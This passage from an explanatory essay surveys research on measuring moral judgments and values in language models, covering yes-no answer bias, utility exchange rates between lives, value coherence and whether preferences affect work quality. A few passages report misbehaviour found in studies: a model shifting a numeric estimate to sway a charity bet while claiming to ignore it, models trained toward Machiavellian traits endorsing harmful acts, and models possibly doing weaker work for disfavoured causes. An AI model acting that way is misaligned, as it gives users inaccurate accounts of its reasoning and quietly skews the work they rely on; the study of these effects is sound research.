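| DeepSeek-R1 | 67 | 58 | 75 | 92 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

Wu and Deng conclude that norms influenced all three models and consequences hardly did. The norm effect is clear for the two older models, which almost never accepted a forbidden act. The evidence about consequences is weaker, because DeepSeek-R1 accepted required acts more often when the costs exceeded the benefits. The CNI model can't represent this pattern, since its C parameter can't be negative.

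The sample is also much smaller than it looks. The temperature was zero, and nearly all the percentages are multiples of one twelfth, so the repetitions must have produced almost the same answers each time. The difference between 75 and 92 percent is therefore only two stories out of twelve.

*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) used a CNI questionnaire to study what happens when copies of a model discuss a dilemma. Six models rated acts that directly harm one person to help others as more acceptable after a discussion than when they answered alone. Groups of people shift in the same direction, and earlier research attributes this to greater sensitivity to consequences. In the model groups, the shift came with lower sensitivity to norms or greater impartiality between strangers and friends, a difference that the acceptability ratings alone would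 not have shown.

*Process dissociation*, a simpler method from psychology, uses only forbidden acts, some with benefits that exceed the harms and some without. It can estimate C but combines N and I into a single tendency to reject the act, equal to N + (1 − N)I. *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026) provides suitable data for models trained to show antisocial traits. The original models endorsed harmful acts in 22.3 percent of cases where both consequences and rules opposed them, and in 49.6 percent of cases where the two conflicted. For models trained to be Machiavellian, the figures were 54.0 and 71.2 percent.

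Applying the equations to these averages gives a C of 0.27 for the original models and 0.17 for the Machiavellian ones. The merged tendency to reject harm falls from 0.69 to 0.35. The training therefore made the models accept more sacrifices even though they became less sensitive to consequences, a pattern also seen in people with psychopathic traits. But the merged tendency would also include a trained tendency to say no, so part of the drop may come from a weaker refusal norm.

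The full CNI model has a similar weakness when the question is whether an act is acceptable, because "yes" always means acting and "no" always means doing nothing. So Qwen's I parameter of 1.00 could reflect a preference for inaction, a refusal norm or a habit of writing "no".

### Saying "no" to opposite questions

Cheung, Maier and Lieder examined inaction and the word "no" in a 2025 *PNAS* study. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, they gave 13 moral dilemmas to four models from 2024 and to 285 people in the United States. The models were more likely than the people to endorse doing nothing.

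The study also found a yes-no bias, which *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) describes as giving the same answer to opposite questions. A model may say "no" both when asked whether it approves of an act and when asked whether it opposes it. In the lever case described earlier, GPT-4o-mini instead usually said "yes", whether this meant pulling the lever or leaving it alone.

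Two questions are enough to separate such a bias from the model's view. Let p₊ be the chance that the model favors the act when "yes" expresses this, and p₋ the chance when "no" expresses it. Then

z = p₊ + p₋ − 1 (the model's stance)

b = p₊ − p₋ (the pull toward "yes")

This *b* is unrelated to the sharpness *b* in the footbridge formula. If a model says "no" 90 percent of the time to both questions, p₊ is 0.1 and p₋ is 0.9, so the pull is −0.8 and the stance is zero. A researcher who asked only whether the model approves would report strong opposition.

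### Position, word and verdict

The tendency to answer "yes" still combines several effects. Huang separated them using 1.35 million answers to 20 dilemmas from ten models, tested in 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting. He switched between "approve" and "oppose" and also reversed the printed order of "yes" and "no". Half the difference between the results for the two orders measures the effect of position, and the average of those results measures the effect of the word.

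Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest pull, −0.91 when "yes" came first. The reported components imply a pull of −0.49 when "no" came first. The average of the two, −0.70, indicates a strong bias toward the word "no". Half the difference, −0.21, indicates a weaker bias toward whichever option came last.

A model that tends to answer "no" may favor the word itself or the negative verdict. To separate the two, Huang told models to answer with a letter, such as A for yes and B for no, and varied what the letters meant and which came first. Sonnet 4.5's preference between the verdicts was then only 0.04, statistically indistinguishable from zero, so its earlier tendency had been to favor the word "no" rather than to reject things.

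GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning showed the opposite pattern. Its pull in ordinary yes-no questions was only −0.08, so a standard check would have found nothing wrong. When it answered with letters, it preferred the affirmative verdict by 0.42, whether that meant approving of the act or opposing it. The preference also appeared with other labels, such as numbers. But when Huang rewrote the whole question instead of only swapping "approve" for "oppose", the preference fell to between 0.07 and 0.13 and was no longer statistically significant. The 0.42 therefore depends as much on how the question was worded as on the model.

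These biases were small in models that often refused and largest where fewer than 1 percent of answers were refusals. This alone doesn't rule out that some "no" answers were really refusals, because a model that writes "no" instead of declining to answer will also have a low refusal rate. The letter answers are better evidence, because if Sonnet 4.5 had been following a rule against endorsing anything, it should have picked whichever letter stood for "no".

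A bias can also go unnoticed because the dilemmas are too easy. Huang models the two chances as

p₊ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ + m)/s)) and p₋ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − m)/s))

where θ is the model's stance from −1 to 1, *m* is the size of the pull and *s* is how gradually the answer changes with the stance. With *m* and *s* both at 0.2, a model with no leaning favors the act 73 percent of the time under one question and 27 percent under the other. If its stance is 0.8, the figures are 99 and 95 percent, and the bias almost disappears.

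This affected how Huang interpreted the models that seemed unbiased. GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 main dilemmas, and the wording still had little effect on its answers. Gemini 3 Flash was close to undecided on only three, and the fit suggests that its small overall pull was the sum of two larger pulls in opposite directions.

Reasoning reduced the largest pulls, moving Sonnet 4.5's overall figure toward zero by 0.70, but it did not remove every bias. With high reasoning effort, Luna's preference for the affirmative verdict fell from 0.42 to 0.22, while its pull in ordinary yes-no questions stayed about the same. Asking for reasoning also doesn't guarantee it, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced none in about 97 percent of calls at the low setting.

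### Reversed scales and free answers

Rating scales avoid "yes" and "no", but models can favor high numbers or the first label. In *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025) asked 15 older models how much they agreed with various statements, including one that innocent people must sometimes die to save more lives. They averaged the results over six versions of the instruction, some with a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and others with the order reversed.

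Suppose a model's view corresponds to 3 on a scale where 7 means strong agreement, but it tends to answer one point too high, so it answers 4. On the reversed scale its view corresponds to 5, so it answers 6, which converts back to 2. The average of 4 and 2 is 3, which matches the model's view.

A model that always answers 7 gets a corrected average of 4, which can be mistaken for a considered neutral view. Marraffini and colleagues therefore checked how much each model's answers varied, and discarded 5 of 30 measurements as too inconsistent. They chose the cutoff by looking at a graph, so a different researcher might have kept some of these or dropped others. Reporting the results for each direction separately would show the size of the bias as well as the corrected average.

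Researchers can also let the model answer in its own words. Huang asked models what they would do, without offering any options, and had two other models classify the replies. About 97.5 percent of the replies committed to a course of action, and where both classifiers identified a decision, they always agreed on it. The results agreed well with Huang's graded ratings, with a typical correlation of 0.87 across dilemmas. Free answers remove the bias toward a particular answer word or letter, but a model trained to be reluctant to endorse killing can express that reluctance just as easily in a sentence. To separate it from a moral rule or a preference for inaction, the researcher still has to vary the story.

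## Whether an inferred value holds in other settings

A value weight estimated from one kind of question is useful for prediction only if it also holds elsewhere. The best-known evidence that models have such general values comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 23 models to compare pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which included "You receive a kayak" and a 10 percent fall in global poverty. For each pair, they asked, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" The models had to answer A or B. The researchers usually asked each question ten times and averaged over both orders of the options.

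They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The chance of choosing outcome *x* over outcome *y* is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the language model should choose *x* 84 percent of the time.

The choices of larger models fitted this formula better and were less often circular. For the largest models, the chance of finding a cycle among three outcomes was below 1 percent. The fitted utilities also predicted some answers to open-ended questions. On questions such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 percent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that coherent values emerge as models get larger.

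### What an exchange rate between lives assumes

Their most widely discussed result is that GPT-4o valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives. To calculate this, they asked about different numbers of lives and fitted a curve for each country X:

U_X(N) = a_X · ln(N) + b_X

If *a* is the same for Japan and the United States, one Japanese life is worth exp((b_Japan − b_US)/a) American lives.

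This exchange rate can be large even when the preference is mild. If the gap between the two *b* values is 0.69 and the two variances add up to 1, the model chooses the Japanese life 75 percent of the time when one life from each country is at stake. If *a*, the model's sensitivity to the number of lives, is 0.3, the same gap gives an exchange rate of ten to one. The rate is about three to one if *a* is 0.6 and about 100 to one if *a* is 0.15. An extreme exchange rate can therefore result from low sensitivity to the number of lives. The forced choice may also have contributed, since GPT-4o always answered "no preference" between nationalities when Khan and colleagues allowed it.

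Unstated beliefs are another possible source. By asking about the "implied" state of the world, the researchers invited the model to fill in missing facts. Suppose that it gives every added year of life the same weight, wherever the person lives. Let *y* be the number of years that each person gains and *q* the chance that they would have survived anyway. One life from country 1 is then worth

y₁(1 − q₁) / (y₂(1 − q₂))

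lives from country 2. According to *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post about a later experiment, newer models rated people from sub-Saharan African countries as much more valuable than people from Western Europe. A model might picture African patients with 40 years ahead of them and no other hope of treatment, and European patients with 15 years ahead and a 60 percent chance of surviving anyway. The exchange rate would be 40/(15 × 0.4), or 6.7, with no bias between nationalities.

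This explanation works less well for Japan and the United States, which both have advanced hospitals and differ in life expectancy by only a few years. It is also hard to think of a medical fact that would explain why GPT-4o traded about ten Christian lives for one atheist life. The model may instead have believed the question was a test of bias in favor of Christians and overcorrected. Researchers could state the patients' ages and prognoses, rule out other treatment, and see how unequal the exchange rate remains.

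Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities stayed similar when they translated the questions into other languages, added typing errors, relabeled the options or put unrelated software logs before the question. This makes it less likely that the utilities are an accident of wording. But none of these changes gives the model new information about the people it would save, so the utilities would stay just as similar if they came from a mistaken belief about those people rather than from a value.

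### Choosing while writing a news article or a vlog

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) varied the task in which models made choices. Five models compared 50 outcomes, either with no context or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. The overall ranking hardly changed (the average correlation between contexts was 0.96), which is unsurprising because the outcomes ranged from nuclear war to a cure for Alzheimer's disease. Rankings within narrower topics were less stable. About 61 percent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. The outcomes included preventing one death in each of seven world regions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above six of these when writing a school essay, two when writing the video script and none in the other contexts.

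The researchers also divided the utility of one outcome by that of another in each of five contexts. For the median pair, the largest ratio was 2.47 times the smallest. This probably overstates the instability, because the largest of five noisy estimates will exceed the smallest even if nothing has changed. Still, paraphrasing had a much smaller effect than context. In a related test with Llama 3.3 70B, the model's ranking of countries changed significantly in 37 percent of comparisons between contexts, but in only 10 percent of the tests for paraphrases.

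A model's answers may differ between settings because its values change or because its beliefs about the reader change. A model writing a school essay may choose what it thinks a teacher would approve of. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate changes in preference from changes in what the model thinks the user expects.

### More of the same good

If a model prefers one outcome to another, it should usually still prefer the first when that outcome gets better. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this with outcomes from the *Utility Engineering* list. They turned each outcome into a seven-tier "value ladder", with three worse versions below the original and three better ones above. For instance, a ladder about Alzheimer's disease might go from a drug that slows the disease to one that halts it to a pill that cures it overnight. They kept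 100 ladders after checking them.

They compared every tier with the same 30 statements from outside the ladder, 20 times each. For each ladder and statement, this gives seven win rates, one for each tier. The curve is strictly monotonic if the win rate never falls as the tier rises:

p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇

The table shows what percentage of curves passed and what percentage had a statistically significant trend across the tiers, for the models tested both with and without reasoning.

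| Model | Monotonic, reasoning off | Monotonic, reasoning on | Significant trend, off | Significant trend, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 | 86.1 | 76.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 | 82.3 | 70.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 | 77.2 | 66.3 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9 | 74.0 | 89.6 | 74.3 |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5 | 70.7 | 79.1 | 75.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 | 63.5 | 58.0 |

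Reasoning made all three GPT-5.4 models more coherent, but larger models were not consistently more coherent than smaller ones. Mini scored higher than the full-size GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning. Coherence averaged only 59.5 percent across the study's 16 configurations, but when the models compared two tiers of the same ladder directly, they picked the better one about 97 percent of the time. They could apparently rank the tiers correctly but often failed to preserve that order when comparing the tiers with something else.

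One extra loss in 20 trials at a higher tier makes a whole curve fail the strict monotonicity test, but a curve that stays at 0 or 100 percent passes even though the tier made no difference to the choice. Such flat curves could explain part of the benefit from reasoning, which reduced the share of curves with a significant trend in every row of the table. The average curve for Opus 4.6, the model with the highest score, was notably flat. So the rise from 41.3 to 58.6 percent for GPT-5.4 may partly reflect more one-sided choices rather than more coherent values.

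A reversal can also come from disbelief. Suppose a model values a drug that halts Alzheimer's at 10 and a pill that cures it overnight at 20, but gives the drug a 90 percent chance of being real and the pill only 30 percent. Their expected values are 9 and 6. If the alternative is worth 7, the model will choose the drug but reject the pill. The curve then falls near the top, even though the model's values are coherent.

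If the model also weighed the drugs this way when comparing them directly, it would reject the pill there too, which seems to conflict with the 97 percent accuracy. But a direct comparison between two tiers looks like a question about which drug would be better if it existed. A comparison with an unrelated outcome doesn't encourage that reading, so the same model could pass one test and fail the other.

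Ajayi and colleagues had GPT-5.5 check the order of the tiers and whether each step was an improvement, but they didn't test whether the tested models found the tiers believable. Researchers could ask the models in a fresh context how probable each tier is, or add to the dilemma that independent experts have confirmed the event. If disbelief is the cause, the reversals should cluster at the least believable tiers and become rarer when the confirmation is added, whereas incoherent values could produce reversals at any tier.

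A model may also expect side effects when a dilemma offers more of a good. With reasoning on, 89 percent of curves about life and species were monotonic, compared with 43 percent for religion and 39 percent for personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce real disagreements in their training data. The lower figure for freedom could also arise if models value freedom consistently but expect that abolishing every limit on speech would increase harassment.

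### Does a preferred outcome lead to better work?

Someone who cares about an outcome will often work harder to bring it about. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models do this. They first fitted utilities for seven models over policies and numbers of people or animals saved, and these utilities predicted 94 percent of new choices. The models then wrote essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures for a supposed competition. They told each model that if its work won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, taken from either the top or the bottom third of that model's own ranking.

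Three other models judged pairs of texts without seeing the promised outcomes. Leaving out ties, they preferred the text written for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval 48.7 to 53.6). That share was no higher when the gap in utility was larger, and texts written with the promise of saving 1,000 people were no better than those written for a competition with nothing at stake. Letting the models reason before writing essays didn't help either.

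The tasks left room for better work. When the researchers directly urged the model to do well, the judges preferred the resulting text 76.8 percent of the time. Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" produced text that the judges preferred 61.2 percent of the time.

One reply is that the models didn't believe in the reward. The effect of a prize on effort should depend roughly on the product

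π · e · ΔU

where π is the chance that the sponsor will pay, *e* is how much extra effort raises the chance of winning, and ΔU is the difference in utility between the outcomes. If the model thinks that the competition is fictional, π is close to zero, and no outcome will motivate it. An exhortation works without this belief because it is simply an instruction.

Zhou and Ackerman have some evidence against this reply. When the sponsor promised to fund something harmful, judges preferred the model's entry to one written for a competition with no stated prize only 40.5 percent of the time. The models evidently responded to the promised consequence. However, a refusal norm could have the same effect even if the models didn't believe the money was real. The researchers removed outright refusals, but a model trained to avoid harmful causes may also write a weaker essay without refusing.

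*Value Leakage* provides better evidence. Users asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and mentioned a bet that would send money to a good or a bad cause depending on whether the estimate exceeded a threshold. Most models shifted their estimates toward the side that helped the good cause. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 lowered its estimate from 54 million to 36 million, just below the 40 million threshold, while stating that it was ignoring the bet. A promise in a prompt can therefore influence a model's answer. But the choice was between a good cause and a bad one, and the estimate decided the bet directly, whereas a better essay only improves the chance of winning.

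A norm about good work could also explain Zhou and Ackerman's result. A professional translator would probably take equal care whether her fee went to her favorite charity or her second favorite. If developers train a model to do its best for every user, its preferences may affect which outcome it chooses without affecting how well it writes. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar split. According to Zhou and Ackerman's summary of that paper, models' preferences predicted their donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

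Some preferences do affect how persistently a model acts. In an exploratory experiment in *Value Leakage*, models tried to send money with a tool that always failed, and they made more attempts for some recipients than for others. In another test, users asked models to pick randomly between two leisure activities. GPT-5.5 tended to pick activities it had rated highly in a separate conversation (correlation 0.81). When it could use a coin-flip tool, the correlation was close to zero.

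Researchers can also avoid promises altogether by making the consequence part of the conversation. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between two tasks and then carry out the one they chose. At the same output length, models generally chose the shorter version of tedious tasks, such as alphabetizing, more often than the shorter version of creative ones. More capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences, as Mazeika and colleagues also found. All 20 models tended to avoid questions that required ethical judgments. This consistency doesn't show whether they dislike such questions or have learned a refusal norm that also affects which tasks they choose.

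### Short choices and long answers

Most people who ask a model about a dilemma want more than a one-letter answer. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, compared short and long answers from five families of small models, all from 2024 or earlier. In the short format, the models chose between two actions in each of 1,360 everyday dilemmas. In one dilemma, Emma must decide whether to disclose her health status publicly. Disclosing it supports honesty and courage, while keeping it private supports privacy and independence. They treated each choice as a match between two teams of values and scored every value with a rating system from online games.

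In the long format, the models wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments about a dilemma, starting with those based on the values they preferred most. GPT-4o identified the values in each argument. If privacy first appeared in the second of ten arguments, for example, its position was 0.2. Values with a lower average position scored higher.

The scores from short and long answers were only weakly correlated, though training the models as assistants modestly improved the agreement. This is a reason not to predict a model's essays from its one-word choices, but the two formats differed in more than length. The short format measured revealed preferences, while the long format, in which models were told to put preferred values first, measured something closer to stated preferences. A model might also choose disclosure because it expects the news to get out anyway, and in the short format that choice would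 still raise its score for honesty and lower its score for privacy.

Comparing long-form answers of different lengths avoids some of these problems. Scores from ten and twenty arguments agreed with each other better than either did with scores from five. Some of the mismatch is probably noise, since repeated answers to the same prompt didn't agree perfectly either. If two methods measured exactly the same values, but each correlated at 0.6 with a repetition of itself, they would correlate with each other at only about 0.6.

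### When moral value affects other ratings

Checking a value with different kinds of questions works best if the model judges each kind separately. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, found that some models mix judgments of morality and grammar. They wrote 68 sentences about good and bad acts, with varying numbers of grammatical errors, and asked for separate ratings of morality and grammar. People's two ratings were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.05), but the correlation was 0.58 for GPT-3.5 and 0.46 for Qwen2.5 7B. On a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen gave a grammatical sentence about abandoning one's children −3.77 for grammar and a sentence about using retirement savings to fund clean water 9.29.

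Other sentences mentioned an object, such as a cheap or an expensive watch, alongside a good or bad act. Qwen's ratings of economic value correlated at 0.73 with people's moral ratings of the acts, but at only 0.24 with the price of the object. When it rated the objects alone, the correlation with price was 0.78. The economic result is harder to interpret than the grammar result because the models rated whole sentences, so their ratings may have reflected the economic value of the act. Removing an internal pattern associated with morality corrected the conflation, which suggests that moral value was directly affecting the other ratings.

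The problem is not universal. For grammar, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Mistral Small did not differ significantly from people, although morality still had some influence on Mistral Small's economic ratings. Where the problem occurs, a single sense of good and bad could make a model's answers agree across several kinds of question, and a researcher might mistake this agreement for independent confirmation of a value.

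Moral disapproval could also distort the beliefs a model reports. A model that rates an immoral sentence as less grammatical may also report a low chance that an immoral push would stop a trolley. To check for this, a researcher could write two versions of the footbridge case, one in which the man volunteers and one in which he doesn't, and ask the model how well written each is. If the model gives the second version a lower rating, the probabilities it reports may be distorted too.

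### What stability says about the source of an answer

If a model gives the same answer across languages, tasks and lengths, that answer is unlikely to come from chance or from the format of one question. But it could come from the weight the model gives a value, a persistent false belief or a refusal norm, since any of these may affect both a news article and a school essay.

A model's answers can stay the same across settings while its values change. With five people on the track, the objector and the doubter described earlier both push the man 20 percent of the time. A model that answered like the objector in a plain dilemma and like the doubter in a news article would look consistent, although its objection to using the man had weakened.

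Conversely, a model's choices can look inconsistent across settings when only its belief about whether the push will work has changed. For example, a model might treat using the man as equivalent to two extra deaths in both settings (*k* = 2). It would start to favor pushing when three people are in danger if it is certain that the push will work, but only when six are in danger if it gives the push a 50 percent chance.

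To find out whether a value carries over, a researcher should therefore measure beliefs again in each setting, vary the number of people at risk, and compare the estimates of *k* instead of the answers. If the model starts pushing at a similar expected number of lives saved in both settings, that is fairly good evidence that the same value weight explains the answers in both. If it never pushes in either, the stability could still come from an absolute prohibition or a trained "no".
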